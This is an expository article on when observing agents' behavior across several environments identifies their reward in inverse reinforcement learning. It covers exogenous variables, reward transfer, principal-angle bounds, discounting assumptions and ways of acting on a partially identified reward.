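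However, observing more agents doesn't always solve the problem. In the two-state example, doubling all the rewards and moving every agent's discount factor halfway towards 0.9 leaves all their policies unchanged, so the observer can't detect the change no matter how many agents they watch. The rewards in the three test problems depend only on the state, so there are fewer ways for a change in discount factors to offset a change in rewards.

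### Choosing the environments

The idea of using several environments is older than the 2021 theorem. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the experimenter choose the environments. They assume that the agent maximizes expected reward without an entropy bonus and that its reward depends only on the state.

If the experimenter can impose any transition law, the method has two stages. The first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either remain in its state or switch to the partner, which shows its preference. One experiment tests all pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. In the second stage, the agent chooses in each of the other states between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to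 the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α when the agent gambles and lowers it when the agent stays, which narrows the range containing the α at which the agent is indifferent. That α gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can run the search for all states in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only with log(n/ε), where n is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

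Just two environments are needed to identify the entropy-regularized agent's reward because its choice frequencies measure how much better one action is than another. An ordinary agent's choices show only whether an action is optimal, so each experiment provides less information. Doubling the ordinary agent's reward also leaves its behavior unchanged, so Amin and Singh recover the reward only up to a scale factor and an additive constant. For the entropy-regularized agent, the known temperature λ fixes the scale.

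Few experimenters can impose any transition law they like. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10×10 maze, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, the best estimate they could get from a standard method was still off by more than 5 on at least one square. For such limited sets of environments, they propose always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most rewards, and prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

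A badly chosen environment can leave much of the reward undetermined. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, while the second leaves more rewards feasible, some of which fail in the first.

### What no number of agents can reveal

Suppose a farmer's state includes the weather, and we add 100 to the farmer's reward for every sunny day. The farmer's choices don't affect the weather, so every plan gains the same expected amount and the farmer behaves as before. This is true for any function of the weather, any discount factor and any climate, so watching farmers elsewhere doesn't reveal whether their reward includes such a term.

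The weather here is an exogenous variable, a part of the state that the agent's actions don't affect. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains one, observing more agents never identifies the reward, even up to a constant (Corollary 6). If the variable has m possible values, at least m − 1 numbers remain unknown. The observer can still learn how the weather affects the farmer's choices, such as how much more irrigation is worth on a dry day, but not whether the farmer likes sunshine for its own sake.

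Exogenous variables are common in economics. Customer demand is exogenous to a shop, and the stock market is exogenous to a small investor. The color of the mouse's square on the chessboard is also exogenous because it alternates with every move, so a second maze would help identify the reward only if it broke that alternation.

### Predicting behavior without knowing the reward

The hidden part of the farmer's reward doesn't matter for predicting what the farmer will plant in a third climate, because the farmer can't control the weather there either. It would matter if the farmer could move somewhere sunnier.

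Rolland and colleagues show that this kind of transfer works exactly when every reward change that leaves the first two agents' policies unchanged is also potential shaping in the third environment. Any reward that fits the first two agents then gives the right policy in the third environment, even if it is far from the true reward. This condition can be checked by adding a third agent to the stacked matrix, which brings n new unknowns. By Theorem 11, transfer holds exactly when the rank rises by n. If it rises by more, some reward that fits the first two agents gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment, and watching the third agent would have taught the observer something new about the reward.

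This tests one new environment at a time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), guarantee that the learned reward transfers to any transition law if the two observed agents' transition laws differ enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a learned reward by how much an agent trained on it would lose in the worst of a set of environments.

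Transfer to a new discount factor is often easier. Two agents in the same environment with different discount factors are enough to predict a third if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action gives the same probabilities for where the agent ends up. An action that always leaves the agent in place commutes with every other action. Without a commuting action, transfer can fail, as Rolland and colleagues show with a three-state example.

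Rolland and colleagues tested transfer to new transition laws in a windy gridworld, where the wind blows the agent one extra step after each move. The state consists of the agent's cell and the wind direction, with 400 combinations, and the wind is exogenous. Each observed agent faced a different distribution of winds. The reward never became identifiable, but observing four agents narrowed it down as far as observing any larger number could, and the reward learned from those four produced the optimal policy under new winds. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions.

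Their other example is a standard investment model from corporate finance. A firm with a certain amount of capital decides how much to invest, while its productivity fluctuates on its own. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. When Rolland and colleagues observed the firm under two levels of productivity volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was 552.

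That leaves 247 numbers unknown besides the constant, and the exogenous variable accounts for only 19 of them. Much of the rest probably comes from how similar the two environments are. Investment adds to capital in the same way in both, so shaping with any function of capital alone cancels in both. The learned reward still predicted the firm's behavior correctly at a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times the higher of the two environments' volatilities. Using this reward for a firm whose machines wear out faster would be risky, because faster wear changes how capital evolves, and the same shaping would generally no longer cancel.

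If the observer knows the form of the reward, the two policies determine it exactly, including the constant. In this model, the firm's reward is its output plus its remaining capital minus its investment. If the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of these three quantities but doesn't know the weights, the test matrix gains three columns and its rank becomes 803, the highest possible. The result on exogenous variables doesn't apply, because no weighted sum of the three quantities depends on productivity alone. A firm's financial statements would show all three, but for most agents the observer would have to guess which quantities matter.

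## What do these results mean for learning what people value?

An observer who learns a person's values usually wants to act on them in circumstances that the person has never faced. If those circumstances could be anything, the observer needs the whole reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a learned reward transfers perfectly to every small change in the transition law only if the observer knows the true reward up to a constant.

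The identification theorems describe when behavior reveals that much. However, they rely on three assumptions that are doubtful for people: the observer has the agents' exact policies, the observer knows how the agents turn rewards into choices, and the agents share one reward.

### When demonstrations run out

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which two environments satisfy the rank condition but give the observer almost no information. A good state is worth 1 per step and a bad state is worth 0, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β.

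The first expert has no influence and chooses at random. At β = 0.01, the second expert avoids the harmful action 50.2 percent of the time. An expert with the opposite reward, −1 in the good state, would avoid it 49.8 percent of the time. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, so an observer who knew the policies exactly could tell which reward is right. But one who has to estimate them from observed choices would need about 50,000 choices in the bad state before the difference was even twice the sampling error.

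In a third environment, the good state is permanent, and an agent in the bad state can either stay there or move to the good one. With the true reward it moves 79 percent of the time, and with the opposite reward 4 percent. An agent that starts in the bad state and follows the opposite reward collects a true total of 5.9, including the entropy bonus, when 15.5 was possible. It loses nothing if it starts in the good state, so the average loss over the two starting states is 4.81. This is a discounted sum over all time. On the scale that the paper uses elsewhere, which multiplies totals by 1 − γ, it is 0.48. (The paper's formula for the third environment seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it gives a loss of about 1.14.)

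If we ignore constants, the rewards that fit the first expert form a line, and so do those that fit the second. The lines cross at the true reward, but at β = 0.01 the angle between them is only about 0.4 degrees, so a tiny error in either line moves the crossing point, and so the estimated reward, a long way.

In larger problems, the potential shaping terms of each environment form a space with many dimensions, and principal angles replace the single angle. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first is always zero because adding a constant is potential shaping in every environment. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size measures how strongly the condition holds.

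Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two transfer theorems with these angles. Suppose that two experts are both within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. In any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, a policy optimal for the learned reward then loses at most

ε̂ / ( C · sin²(θ₂/2) )

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and C is a constant. When the angle is small, halving it means that the learned reward must fit four times as closely for the same guarantee. The other theorem concerns a reward learned from one expert. It transfers approximately to environments whose largest principal angle with the expert's is small, though some of the possible loss remains even with unlimited data.

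The guarantee is weak in practice. C contains the factor exp(−2R/(λ(1−γ))), where R is the largest possible reward, and in the two-state example this factor is about 1/485,000,000. The theorem covers the worst case, and the true loss may be far smaller. In gridworld simulations with one expert facing north wind and another facing east wind, stronger wind came with a larger second angle and better transfer of the learned reward.

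An observer with few demonstrations can also choose where to collect them. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts with a warm-up that cycles through a fixed set of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behavior would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the warm-up, the largest loss across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Adding environments lengthens the warm-up but doesn't change this rate.

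In a test with 100 random mazes, the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This version skipped the warm-up that the proof requires, and the version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the remaining cells were all worth the same. When all the environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing among them didn't help.

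The experts in these tests were simulated agents whose reward was a weighted sum of known features, and the method used their true temperature. Assuming the wrong temperature adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove.

### Values or mistakes?

If we multiply the reward and λ by the same positive number, V and Q scale by that number too, and Q/λ stays the same. The policy depends only on Q/λ, so behavior doesn't change in any environment. An observer who doesn't know λ therefore can't learn the scale of the reward, however many environments they use. This means they may be unable to tell whether a person has mild preferences and chooses carefully or has strong preferences and chooses carelessly.

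Not knowing the scale of one person's reward is often harmless, because the policy that maximizes a reward also maximizes twice that reward. The scale matters when a decision weighs one person's reward against another's. An observer who assumes λ = 1 for everyone will conclude that people who choose less randomly care more about the outcome.

Multiplying both by −1 also leaves the policy unchanged. The agent then has the opposite reward and tends to choose whatever is worst by that reward. Behavior alone doesn't rule out this description, even though nobody would take it seriously for a person.

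In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a general argument. Any behavior fits many combinations of a reward and a decision rule. The agent may be perfectly rational and want what it does, want the opposite and always fail, or want nothing and follow a fixed habit. A preference for simplicity doesn't exclude these degenerate explanations, because they are about as simple as any other. The observer has to make assumptions about how people make mistakes, and the evidence for those assumptions has to come from somewhere other than the behavior being explained.

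Such assumptions will never be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model of behavior is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

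Rewards inferred with the entropy-regularized model are sensitive to rare actions because they depend on the logarithms of action probabilities. Suppose a person with λ = 1 would deliberately choose the worse of two buttons once in a million times, but presses it by accident once in a thousand. The accidents change the observed policy by only a tenth of a percentage point, but an observer who takes them for choices infers that the worse button's reward is 6.9 lower than the other's, when it is really 13.8 lower.

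### Impatience

People also don't seem to discount the future by a constant factor. Behavioral research suggests that hyperbolic discounting fits their behavior better. It multiplies a reward t steps away by a weight such as 1/(1+t), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. Going home gives 0 at any point. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

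A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it, and a resolute person sticks to the original plan. All three have the same reward, so an observer has to know which kind of person they are watching to infer it. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor would infer that the naive person enjoys buying memberships.

Even an observer who knows how the person discounts and has unlimited data may infer a reward that is misleading for planning with a constant discount factor γ, which the observer might use to help the person act consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person's weight on the next step differs from γ, then for every reward there is another that produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds in every environment that ends after a bounded number of steps and in which the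 agent has some influence over where it goes. If the weights first differ at a later step, it still happens in some environments. This is again because potential shaping depends on how the agent discounts. The theorem shows that a misleading reward exists, but an algorithm might not pick it.

If the discount factor is constant but unknown, one agent's behavior fits any value of it, because the one-agent theorem gives a reward that explains the behavior at each value. Economists often just assume a value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study a better-founded approach that compares situations with different future prospects but the same present reward. For example, a textbook's expected resale price may affect whether a student buys it without affecting how useful it is this term. If students respond strongly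 to the resale price, they are patient.

Abbring and Daljord show that one such comparison generally narrows the discount factor to a finite list of candidates, leaving aside values very close to 1. Economists had commonly assumed that it was enough to determine the discount factor, and for some problems, such as deciding when to stop, it is. The result also requires a convention about the reward of one action. The comparison makes the model testable, because some patterns of choice don't fit any discount factor.

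### Do two people want the same thing?

Using two agents to identify a reward works only if both have the same reward. The two-state example shows how large the error can be when they don't. Ann has a discount factor of 0.9 and is indifferent to everything, so she chooses each action with probability 0.5. Ben has a discount factor of 0.5 and receives 8 more per step in B than in A, whatever he does. Being in B on the next step is worth 4 more to him after discounting, so in either state he chooses to be in B next with probability 0.982.

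These are the same two policies that earlier revealed a reward with D = 10. An observer who assumes that Ann and Ben share a reward therefore finds one that fits perfectly and is unique up to a constant, but it is neither Ann's nor Ben's. If "move" stopped working, the observer would expect both to choose it in A almost every time, but both would choose it only half the time.

With more actions, Ann and Ben would be less likely to fit a shared reward by accident. Watching one person in two settings avoids comparing different people, but the person's tastes or patience may change between the two. Abbring and Daljord point out that estimated discount factors vary substantially with the kind of choice. The description of the state also has to include everything the person cares about. If it leaves out how dangerous the roads are, someone who cycles in one city and drives in another will seem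 to want different things in each, even if they want the same things in both.

### New powers

The farmer's behavior never showed whether they like sunshine for its own sake, because they couldn't change the weather. Suppose a system learns the farmer's reward and can also seed clouds. Its decision to seed them will depend partly on a number in the learned reward for how much better a sunny day is than a rainy one, apart from the effect on the crops. That number may have been set to zero by convention, or it may depend on where the learning algorithm started.

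We can infer from the theorems that, in general, when a system can control things that people could not, its choices about those things depend on a part of the reward that people's behavior never revealed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supports this inference with a bound on the loss in environments outside the observed set. The bound has an extra term that no number of demonstrations can reduce, and this term is larger when good behavior in those environments depends more on the unrevealed parts of the reward.

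Weak control causes a milder version of the problem. The second expert with β = 0.01 had only slight influence over its next state, so its behavior gave only slight evidence about which state it preferred. This conclusion assumes that the reward can take any form. If the observer knew that the farmer cares about weather only through the harvest, nothing would be hidden.

### Acting on an incomplete reward

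One reply is that the observer rarely needs the whole reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proposed in 2023 checking only whether all feasible rewards are equivalent for the task at hand. An observer advising the farmer on what to plant, for instance, doesn't need to know whether the farmer likes sunshine. This check requires knowing the task in advance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add that equivalence can be hard to check and that, when the rewards aren't equivalent, the check doesn't show how much their differences matter for the task.

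They propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the feasible reward set is smallest. A larger value of that loss means the data are less informative for the task. Suppose an observer has to choose for the coin-flipping agent, with γ = 0.9, in state A after "move" has stopped working. The reward for moving exceeds the reward for staying by 0.9·D, where D = v(A) − v(B) is unknown. If D lies between −10 and 10, always choosing the same action could lose 9 per step, or 90 in total. Choosing at random loses at most 45, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

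So the data are very uninformative for this task, and the observer might do better to ask the agent than to act. The figure also depends on the assumed bounds. If D could be ten times as large, so could the loss. Without any bounds, the loss would be infinite.

A less cautious approach is to minimize the average loss over the feasible set. Since a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, this amounts to planning with the average reward. In the example, averaging evenly over D from −10 to 10 gives D = 0, and every choice looks equally good. The answer depends on the weights given to the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that weighting all rewards in a box equally makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the expert. They construct weights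 that avoid this bias and derive a formula for the average reward. These weights are less arbitrary, but they add no information about what the person wants.

Other kinds of feedback can add such information. An agent chooses only among paths that start where it is, and potential shaping adds the same amount to all of them. A researcher can ask a person to compare paths with different starting points, such as a life that begins in A with one that begins in B, or a sunny year with a rainy one. If the person's answers follow a known choice rule with a known temperature, how often they choose each option reveals the missing difference.

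*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, corrections of a path, and emergency stops. Comparisons narrow down the reward the most when data is unlimited, because they can rank any two paths. But with only five queries, demonstrations do better, because each one shows that a path beats many alternatives. Even unlimited comparisons can leave some ambiguity if they all come from one environment.

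The paper's method therefore chooses environments first and queries second. In a test on 50 gridworlds with the same reward, 10 were held out, and the learned reward also led to optimal behavior in those 10. However, the method relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward and gives error-free feedback. A farmer who has never had any control over the weather may not know how much sunshine they would choose, and the observer would have to interpret their answer to a hypothetical question just like any other behavior.
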